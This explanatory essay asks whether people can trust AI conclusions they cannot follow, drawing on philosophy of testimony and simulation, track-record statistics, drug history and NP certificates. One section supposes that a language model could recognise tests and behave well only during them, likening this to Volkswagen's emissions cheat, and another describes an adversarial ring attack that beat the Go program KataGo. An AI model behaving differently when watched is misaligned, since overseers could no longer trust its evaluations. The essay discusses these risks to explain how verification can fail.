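# Can humans verify AI conclusions they cannot understand?

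## What is the difference between verifying a conclusion and understanding it?

AI systems now produce proofs, predictions and recommendations, often without any person having followed the reasoning behind them. People still have to decide whether to accept the results. Philosophers have long asked what entitles someone to a belief whose grounds they cannot see, originally when discussing testimony and expertise, and more recently when discussing computer simulation. Any answer depends on the difference between establishing that a conclusion is correct and knowing why it is correct.

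Suppose a computer program prints 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by adding 80 × 97 = 7,760 and 3 × 97 = 291 to get 8,051. Learning more about the program would not make the equation more certain. But the multiplication doesn't show how the program found the factors. It may have tried every possible divisor, or it may have used a shortcut. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls being given five minutes to factor this same number in a school mathematics contest around 1960. He spent too long looking for a shortcut before he began dividing, and missed the problem. The shortcut is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 83 and 97. Understanding this method, unlike checking the multiplication, enables a person to factor 9,991 almost at sight (100² − 3² = 97 × 103) and to recognize that the method is of little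 help when the two factors are far apart.

**Verification** means establishing that a conclusion is correct, or that it meets a stated standard, by a test that may not show why. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 verifies that their product is 8,051. The test covers only that claim, so checking that 83 and 97 are prime requires another test.

An **explanation** is an account of why a conclusion holds or of how a system reached it. These accounts can differ. The difference of squares explains why 8,051 has the factors it does, even if the program found them by trying divisors one by one. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) defends explanations of the first kind because they let colleagues assess and challenge a conclusion, even if the explanations don't describe the process that led to it. **Faithfulness** is the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process that produced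 the answer. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, warn that a language model's justification may bear no reliable relation to the computation behind its output, and that people, too, often make up their reasons afterwards.

**Understanding** a conclusion is the ability to say why it holds, defend it against objections and apply it to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but will probably keep asking questions until they see how it does so. Philosophers disagree about whether this ability is more than a large amount of ordinary knowledge, but either way it differs from merely checking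 that a conclusion is true.

**Justification** consists of reasons showing that a conclusion or decision meets the standards that apply to it, and truth may not be the only standard. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates epistemic justification, which concerns the reliability of a model's output, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected. A bank's model might predict defaults accurately and still reject an applicant for reasons the bank could not morally defend. But a model with unreliable outputs will almost inevitably treat people unfairly as well.

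### The answer, the reasoning and the system

A person can check an AI's answer, the reasoning offered for it, or the system that produced it. People can easily mistake success at one of these for success at the others.

A right answer can come with bad reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzes 10,734 reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer, from three small language models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct final answers rested on flawed reasoning. Those percentages depend on the researchers' threshold for sound reasoning, and the models are far weaker than current ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an older manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems. When OpenAI's o1 reached the right final answer in that analysis, its solution was fully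 correct only 12.5% of the time. Neither figure is strong evidence about the best systems of late 2026, but both show that checking only the final answer reveals little about the reasoning behind it.

Sound reasoning can also answer the wrong question. Mathematicians increasingly use proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) points out that such a program will certify "a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem". An accountant makes a similar mistake by correctly working out last year's tax when the client asked about this year's.

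Checking the system usually means looking at its track record, or how often it was right in cases where the correct answer became known. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a careful test of this sort. The First Proof project collected ten research-level problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online, gave them to four AI systems, and had experts referee the results. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. That is an impressive record, though it pools four systems and any single one may have done worse. A mathematician can use it to get some idea of the odds that the next AI proof is sound, but not to determine whether a particular proof is.

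In factoring, we can be certain of an answer without fully understanding the method that found it. Pomerance explains that the standard estimate of how long some factoring methods take assumes that certain numbers behave as if they were random, which nobody had proved when he wrote. The results are no less certain for this, because anyone can test a proposed factor by division.

### Checks without reasons, reasons without checks

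Verification and understanding can each occur without the other. Ordinary life supplies all four combinations.

| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified** | A lamp goes out. Its owner sees that the bulb has blown, fits a new one, and the lamp lights. | A phone freezes. Switching it off and on cures it every time, and the owner has no idea why. |
| **Not verified** | A mechanic correctly works out why a car keeps stalling, but has not yet changed the part to find out. | A friend explains fluently that summer is warm because the Earth is then nearer the sun. The listener finds this clear, and it is false. |

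The two states in the bottom row are a problem because they can feel the same to the person in them. The story about summer has a mechanism and starts from the fact that the Earth's distance from the sun varies. It even seems to apply to new cases, but one of them shows that it is wrong. If distance caused the seasons, Australia and Europe would have summer at the same time. Until the listener thinks of that, they can't tell their own state of mind from the mechanic's.

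Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, wrote in the 1960s that a poor explanation may still give the questioner "a sense of having attained some understanding" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Psychologists have since found that people commonly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they do not. Fluent explanations make this worse. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) observes that, among people, a fluent explanation has long counted as a sign that the speaker understands the subject. Language models routinely produce the right vocabulary and a confident causal story, so fluency is weaker evidence of understanding when the speaker is a model. In experiments that Lumbroso (2026) summarises in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong AI advice.

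So a check can verify a conclusion without showing why it is true, and an explanation can give reasons for a conclusion without verifying it. Mathematicians rarely had to choose between verification and understanding, because a reader who worked through a proof usually gained both. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites, names "certainty and understanding" as the dual purpose of proof. A program that checks a proof can provide the certainty even if no one has read the proof.

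### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard account of why a person may be unable to follow a computation in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). The paper is about computer simulations, in which a program calculates step by step approximately how a mathematical model, such as a model of a storm, behaves. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

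Opacity in the weaker sense is common and depends on the person, so bookbinding is opaque to most readers but not to a binder. It also depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step as part of what justifies a theorem while another thinks it too trivial to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a more radical view of relevance from the philosophers Durán and Formanek, who argue that a person may not need to know any internal feature of a process to judge it reliable.

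People can fail to understand a computation for two reasons. The first is the number of steps. Humphreys observes that most simulations involve computations so fast and complex that no person or group of people can reproduce them in practice. Each operation may be simple arithmetic, but there are too many of them. The second reason is a lack of concepts, which Humphreys illustrates with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water and prints the results. Someone could read every line of the printout without recognising turbulence or temperature, unless they already knew what to look for.

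*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility of AI-made proofs and technologies that humans can test and use without having the concepts to understand why they work. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts proofs that would be unreadable because they have too many separate cases for one lifetime and a structure too alien to grasp. These two obstacles need different remedies. More readers or a faster machine can get through a long list of simple steps, but if a concept is missing, somebody has to form it and then teach it.

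Some systems are opaque only because their owners keep them secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation indicates that complexity is not the problem, so disclosing how it works would remove the opacity.

Doboszewski and Elder do not think that opacity by itself rules out trust. Scientists have relied on microscopes and other instruments without knowing in detail how they work. Doboszewski and Elder consider the use of machine learning to turn sparse radio-telescope data into images of black holes. They would accept this use without requiring scientists to understand how the model works inside, but only where other methods provide an independent check on the results.

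### Taking an expert's word

Most of what an educated person believes about medicine or physics came from other people. Philosophers call this testimony, a term that covers any case of one person telling another something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the main dispute to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that people are right to believe what others tell them only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid argued that children are right to trust others before they have any such experience, because trust is a natural faculty that experience later restrains. Reid's argument is about believing other people, so it gives little direct support for believing a machine by default. Hume's requirement of a track record is easier to apply to machines.

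In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a layperson who believes a claim because they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for example that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, and add nothing to the evidence for the claim. Hardwig still considers the belief rational, because anyone who insisted on judging everything for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

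Experts are in the same position toward each other. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 involving charmed particles. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knower in such cases is the community.

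He grants that an expert may be biased, lying, or covering for colleagues, and that such suspicions weigh more with a layperson than with a fellow expert, who can test the argument without relying on the character of the person making it. Where the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief if they can. An expert's word also doesn't reliably pass on understanding. A passenger who hears that the next train arrives at 4:15 now knows it, but students who hear a teacher explain how type II diabetes works may not understand it as the teacher does. Some philosophers reply that understanding can be passed on in easy cases, as when a friend who arrives late says "traffic" and the listener understands why.

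Hardwig's condition that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence is difficult to apply to AI. In the physics experiment, the people with the evidence were spread across a large team. Humphreys saw that computation is different, because humans could not follow the whole process even if they divided the work among themselves. Some philosophers have proposed trusting simulations much as people trust testimony, because of the experts who build them and the mathematics they run on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Symons and Alvarado object that trust in the experts and the mathematics does not transfer so easily to the simulation. People do not trust a mathematician simply because the rules of mathematics are sound; they want evidence of that mathematician's own ability. By the same reasoning, an AI's conclusion needs its own support, either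 from a test of the answer or from the system's track record.

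## Why do we accept natural phenomena nobody can explain, and does the same hold for AI?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. Few patients saw this as a reason to refuse it, because the pain went away. If measured results can justify taking an unexplained drug, they might also justify accepting an unexplained answer from an AI system. Whether they do depends on whether people can gather the same kinds of evidence about AI, and some kinds are much harder to get for AI than for drugs.

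### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. People already knew by then that the drug worked, because millions of them had taken the same compound for the same complaints and noticed whether they felt better.

Any one headache might have gone away by itself, so doctors also need to know what happens to people who don't take the drug. In 1949, for example, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts had calmed ten patients with mania. Ten patients were too few to prove much, and the theory that led Cade to try lithium was wrong. A Danish trial led by Poul Christian Baastrup and Mogens Schou provided much better evidence in 1970. Of 84 patients who were already taking lithium, 45 continued and 39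 switched to a dummy pill without knowing it. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, while none of the patients still taking lithium had. Researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood.

Surgeons adopted general anaesthesia before they had good evidence that it was safe. The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether at a Boston hospital in October 1846, and surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year. Chloroform followed in 1847. In January 1848 a fifteen-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail. Chloroform put nearly every patient to sleep, but doctors needed a great many operations to learn how often it killed. Researchers have since found proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they still cannot fully explain how the drugs remove consciousness.

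Acceptance of these drugs came to rest on repeated, independent measurements and on trials that compared treated with untreated patients. Doctors also learned to stay within tested limits. The helpful dose of lithium is close to a poisonous one, so they monitor the level in the patient's blood. Patients, doctors and manufacturers had a stake in the results, which is why the Danish trial hid from patients what they were taking. The researchers only had to guard against people's influence on the results, because lithium acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

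### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should accept accurate but unexplained AI on similar terms. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors rarely know as much. London argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, a careful test of results deserves more trust than a theory about what causes them.

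An explanation for a treatment can be clear and plausible but wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Researchers also expected high doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because the people taking it were getting more cancer and dying more often. Requiring doctors to explain their treatments would not have protected these patients.

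London concludes that a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "simply a lethal prejudice". But he thinks a system needs more than a good score before doctors should trust it. He wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on, as they limit a drug to certain conditions. He also wants developers to test it on data from varied settings and compare it with ordinary care in forward-looking trials, and hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards.

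One of London's examples shows why the exact task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have endangered asthma patients. London argues that the prediction was correct about who was likely to die given the usual care, but wrong about who most needed care. This seems right, but the researchers noticed the problem because they had also trained a readable, rule-based model on the same records and saw its odd rule about asthma. Testing the network's accuracy on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

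Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, grant that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether, and they list further examples, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy. But they object that an accurate diagnosis does not by itself make a patient better. A doctor has to decide what to do with it, and may ignore or misapply the output of a system that gives no reasons. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good. This is a fair point about what to measure, and it fits the comparison with drugs quite well. Drug trials count relapses and deaths, so a trial of a medical AI should too, with real doctors using the system.

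### Are people any easier to see into?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, compare AI with human decision-makers rather than with drugs. A loan officer may cite an applicant's income when the decision rested mostly on a smart suit and a good first impression. Chater and Myers noted that people often make up their reasons afterwards. We accept this. If Mary says she stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody asks what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues see a double standard when people demand an account of a machine's inner workings but accept a few sentences from a human official. They fear this double standard will keep better systems out of law and medicine.

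This diagnosis has some psychological support. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human minds are opaque but argues that they are opaque in a safer way. Human thinking evolved slowly and works similarly in most people, so we have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems change quickly, developers build them from different data for different purposes, and their mistakes can be quite unlike ours. Patil and Heinrichs, in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, describe an image classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign because someone had stuck a few small black and white rectangles on it, a mistake no child who knows road signs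 would make.

Hill's reply matters for track records because we use our knowledge of people to fill the gaps in a short test. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour and then licenses them for decades. The test doesn't include a child running into the road or a cow on a motorway, but the examiner can assume that someone who passed will recognise both. The examiner couldn't safely assume the same of a driving system that did equally well on the test.

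In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend the double standard for another reason. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people in 2018. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, and the control software pushed the nose down. Investigators most needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which they wouldn't learn from being told that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. Engineers can inspect and change such a design in a way they can't with a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that we have more responsibility for what our machines do, and so should expect more transparency from them. That is a good reason to look inside a system before a crash as well as after one, though it doesn't show that a well-tested system's next answer is likely to be wrong.

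### Trust in a process that is usually right

The philosophical theory of **reliabilism** would justify relying on methods that work but that nobody can explain. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes one today, it will probably make another tomorrow.

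Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations under the name **computational reliabilism**. Researchers may believe the results of an opaque simulation if the simulation is a reliable process. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that it is:

- *Verification and validation.* Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements. (Verification has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this text.)
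- *Robustness analysis.* They build several different models of the same thing and see whether the result survives the differences.
- *A history of success and failure* with similar methods.
- *Expert knowledge*, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Unlike Goldman, they expect researchers to have reasons for trusting each of these sources. A simulation that needs random numbers, for example, is only as reliable as its random-number generator. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) uses the same theory to defend opaque AI in medicine.

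The theory gives fewer grounds for trusting AI than for trusting simulations. A weather simulation is supposed to solve known equations, and a programmer can check whether it does. A neural network that spots tumours has no such equations to check against. Developers can still check its code and compare its outputs with biopsies, but trust in it depends much more on its track record.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record is not enough to justify trust, at least for deep learning. In deep learning, a computer adjusts a large network until its outputs match a set of examples. Training often produces several networks that do equally well on the test but behave quite differently in use. Some data also contain many kinds of rare events, and even a large test will miss most of them. Scientists can't tell where a network will fail without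 seeing what it has learned.

Seventeenth-century astronomers trusted their telescopes without knowing why the lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists defined pH. Duede thinks these instruments differ from neural networks because a physical process connects each instrument to the thing it measures. The mercury in a thermometer expands when heated, whatever anyone believes about it. A neural network calculates its output from a formula it has learned, and no law of nature guarantees that the formula is right. Computer simulations also calculate their outputs, but their designers know the principles behind the calculation.

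Duede slightly overstates the contrast. When a network processes a photograph of a retina, light from a real eye does cause the output, by way of a camera. But we don't know how widely we can rely on that connection. A lens that bends light correctly in one city will do so in another, whereas a network that classifies retinal photographs correctly at one hospital may have learned something about that hospital's camera, and so may fail elsewhere.

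Duede and Koskinen each give a reason scientists may not be able to trust an AI as they trust an expert. Duede applies Hardwig's condition that someone in a chain of trust must have the evidence. Even if a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them as one mathematician can examine another's proof. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, adds that scientists depend on colleagues who can take responsibility for what they say. An AI can't take that responsibility, and Koskinen calls scientists' reliance on it "blind".

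Duede still thinks that scientists' trust in deep learning can be justified, but in a new way that philosophers have yet to work out, probably through experiments on the networks themselves. Like Doboszewski and Elder, he accepts opacity where people can check an output independently. Many AI systems now write out proofs and arguments as well as predictions, and where people with the right expertise can check these, the comparison between AI and human experts works better than it did in 2022.

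Humphreys argues that a single mistake can be bad enough to change our opinion of a process with an excellent record. If a face-recognition program identifies hundreds of suspects correctly and then names an innocent person, its success rate hardly moves, but Humphreys would no longer call it reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors happen when some particular ground for trust was missing or inadequate, and that people can look for the gap in advance. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but that success had little bearing on the new rocket, which flew differently and produced a number too large for the software to store. Engineers had not properly checked the old code against the new flight path.

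### How an AI's answer differs from an event in nature

When aspirin eases a headache, the relief is what the patient wanted. An AI's output is usually a claim about something else. If a system predicts from a brain scan that a patient will develop Alzheimer's disease, neither the patient nor the doctor can tell from the prediction whether it is true. The system can build a track record only as outcomes become known. That may take ten years, and by then the hospital will probably be using another system.

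Patil and Heinrichs suggest getting around the delay by having the system also predict things the doctor already knows, such as the patient's age and sex, from the same scan. If it got those wrong, the doctor would have reason to doubt the diagnosis. They admit this isn't proof. The check would catch a corrupted scan or a mixed-up file, but a system could be excellent at guessing age and poor at predicting disease.

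An AI's track record is also harder to apply to an unusual question. Thousands of similar patients take the same drug, but a person may ask an AI something that nobody has asked before or will ask again. They then have to decide which past questions were similar. A system that is right about 95% of legal questions may be right about 99% of those on parking fines and 60% of those on maritime insurance, so the overall figure would mislead someone asking about maritime insurance.

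An AI product can also change after people have tested it. The aspirin molecule is the same today as it was in 1899, but a company can replace the model behind a product overnight, or give it new instructions and tools, without changing the product's name. The old version's track record may still be relevant to the new one, but somebody has to show that it is.

Finally, training selects for outputs that score well, and those aren't always right. Durán mentions a well-known classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to become an economic problem, as AI agents produce work that does well on what people measure and badly on what they wanted but didn't measure.

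Medicine has had the same trouble. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The trial showed this because it counted deaths. With AI the gap between score and goal can be harder to find, because training may involve millions of rounds of adjustment, each rewarding the score.

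### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system has answered 300 questions and all 300 answers were right. How often might it still be wrong?

If the system fails with probability *p* each time, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still. Statisticians would therefore say, after 300 correct answers in a row, that the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* correct answers in a row, the upper limit at that confidence level is approximately 3/*n*.

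| Independent cases with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

If one case fails, testers need about 470 cases instead of 300 to support the 1% limit. In the lithium trial, none of the 45 patients who stayed on the drug relapsed. Taken alone, that result is compatible with a relapse rate of more than 6% over the five months. The trial was still convincing because so many of the other patients relapsed.

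These numbers are good enough for many uses. A 1% error rate would be excellent in a system that suggests which emails to answer first. In a system that sets drug doses in a large hospital, even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 might mean a serious mistake every few weeks, and proving a rate that low takes 30,000 cases where someone has established the right dose. The limit also covers failures of every severity, so testers have to count catastrophic errors separately.

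The calculation depends on assumptions that are easy to break. One is that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 cases are X-rays from 30 patients, ten from each, and the system gets either all or none of a patient's X-rays right. The testers then have only 30 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

Another assumption is that future cases will resemble past ones. Imagine a diagnostic system that is always right except that it misses every case of one rare condition. If 1% of patients have the condition, there is about a 5% chance that a test of 300 patients will include none of them. If the hospital then opens a clinic where 20% of patients have it, the system will misdiagnose about a fifth of the patients there. This can happen without any change to the system or any dishonesty in the original test.

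Selection can also make a track record misleading. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on 300 cases each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one version will make no mistakes. A customer who sees only that version's results will overestimate its reliability. The same thing happens when a company publishes only its successes, or when users remember only the answers that impressed them. The remedy is to test the chosen version again on new cases.

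### When the system can recognise the test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use. Drugs do, but in 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to behave differently. The cars' software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have added to the misleading evidence that the cars were clean.

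Volkswagen's engineers had to write this behaviour into the software. A language model could learn something similar in training, because tests often look different from real work. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. A model that recognises a test might still work just as carefully outside it, but a tester who sees only the tests can't tell whether it does, even after 30,000 clean results.

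Testers can do better by choosing cases at random from real use after the system has answered them, then checking the answers. The system can't treat those cases specially, because they haven't been chosen when it answers. This works only if someone can find out the right answers later, and it finds dangerous errors only after they have happened.

### Weather forecasts and the game of Go

Weather forecasting meets most of these conditions without anyone arranging it. Forecasters publish a forecast before the weather it describes, and within days everyone can compare the two. Forecasters make this comparison every day, all over the world, using measurements the forecasting system can't influence.

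AI models have done very well on these terms. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that forecast, began running its own AI model alongside it as a regular service in February 2025. In a preliminary comparison for the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm positions were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the main US physics-based model. Forecasters have good reason to use these AI models, even though nobody can follow how they get from today's weather to next week's forecast.

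Even here the number of cases is smaller than it looks, because that season had only 13 named storms and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share their errors. Extreme weather is rare by definition. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how this rarity could affect forecasts by training an AI weather model on data without any of the strongest tropical cyclones. When they gave it the early stages of such cyclones, it consistently underestimated how strong they would become. A good average score over ordinary days would not have revealed this problem. Forecasters can limit the risk by continuing to run physics-based models and paying attention when these disagree with the AI.

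KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also had an outstanding record and was far stronger than any human player in ordinary games. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. That program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was poor at Go and lost to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a group of the second program's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The trick was simple enough for people to learn, and in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

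KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and researchers tried other defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Tom Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none stopped new attackers trained to beat them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

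KataGo's record in ordinary play remained a good guide to how it would do against someone playing normally. But an opponent can choose which positions to aim for, so a weakness that almost never comes up by chance can come up in every game. Weather forecasters don't face an opponent like this, but a bank's fraud detector does, because fraudsters will keep trying things until something gets through, and then do it again.

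## How can a checker confirm an answer it could not have found?

For some questions, people can test the answer itself instead of relying on a track record, which didn't protect KataGo against a determined opponent. In Sudoku, for example, the solver has to fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains all the digits from 1 to 9. Finding the digits may take an hour, but checking them takes a couple of minutes because there are only 27 groups to read.

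### Answers that come with a certificate

The completed grid is a **certificate**, extra data that makes an answer quick to check. Here the answer is "yes, this puzzle has a solution", and the grid proves it.

Computer scientists use certificates to define a class of problems called **NP**. A type of yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, n. When n is 100, a check that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A search that takes 2ⁿ steps would take the fastest supercomputer tens of thousands of years.

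The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Someone at Facebook's parent company has to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. A program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs. Without a list, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

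A certificate that proves a "yes" answer may be useless for proving a "no". Suppose a delivery driver asks whether she can visit 50 towns and get home in under 2,000 km. If an AI gives her a route of 1,940 km, she can add up the distances and be sure. But if it says that no shorter route exists, the route alone can't prove it, because she would have to rule out every other route. Software can often prove this for a particular map, but the proof may be enormous, and nobody knows a kind of certificate that stays short for every map.

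As of early December 2026, mathematicians had not settled whether finding an answer is harder than checking one. This is the P versus NP problem, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different.

AI systems had by then settled two related conjectures. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which the solver has to make a long list of logical conditions true at once. It held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's method takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time. It has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the method amounts to trying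 every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, more than any computer could store.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a version of the P versus NP conjecture for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such calculations may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP. He doesn't expect to see that problem solved in his lifetime. Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and wrote a day later that he felt a proof was not far off.

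Even if somebody found a practical way to solve every problem in NP, people could still use certificates to check the answers as they do now. They would have less need for others to find the answers for them.

### Checking a multiplication by tossing coins

Sometimes a checker can test an answer without a certificate, if she accepts a tiny risk of error. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get an entry in the product of two matrices, one multiplies a row of the first by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

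Let matrix A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let matrix B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Suppose a program returns C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), as the product AB. The last entry is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

Freivalds's test finds the error without working out the product. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C to make a list *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. If C is right, the two must be equal. With two columns there are only four possible lists:

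| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Exposes the error |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Exposes the error |

Half the lists reveal the error, and at least half will do so for a wrong product of any size. If a column of C contains a mistake, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that column's position. Changing the 0 there to a 1 adds the true column to A(B*r*) and the false column to C*r*. Because these columns are different, A(B*r*) and C*r* must differ for at least one list in each pair. Each round therefore misses the error with a probability of at most one half, and 20 independent rounds all miss it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576.

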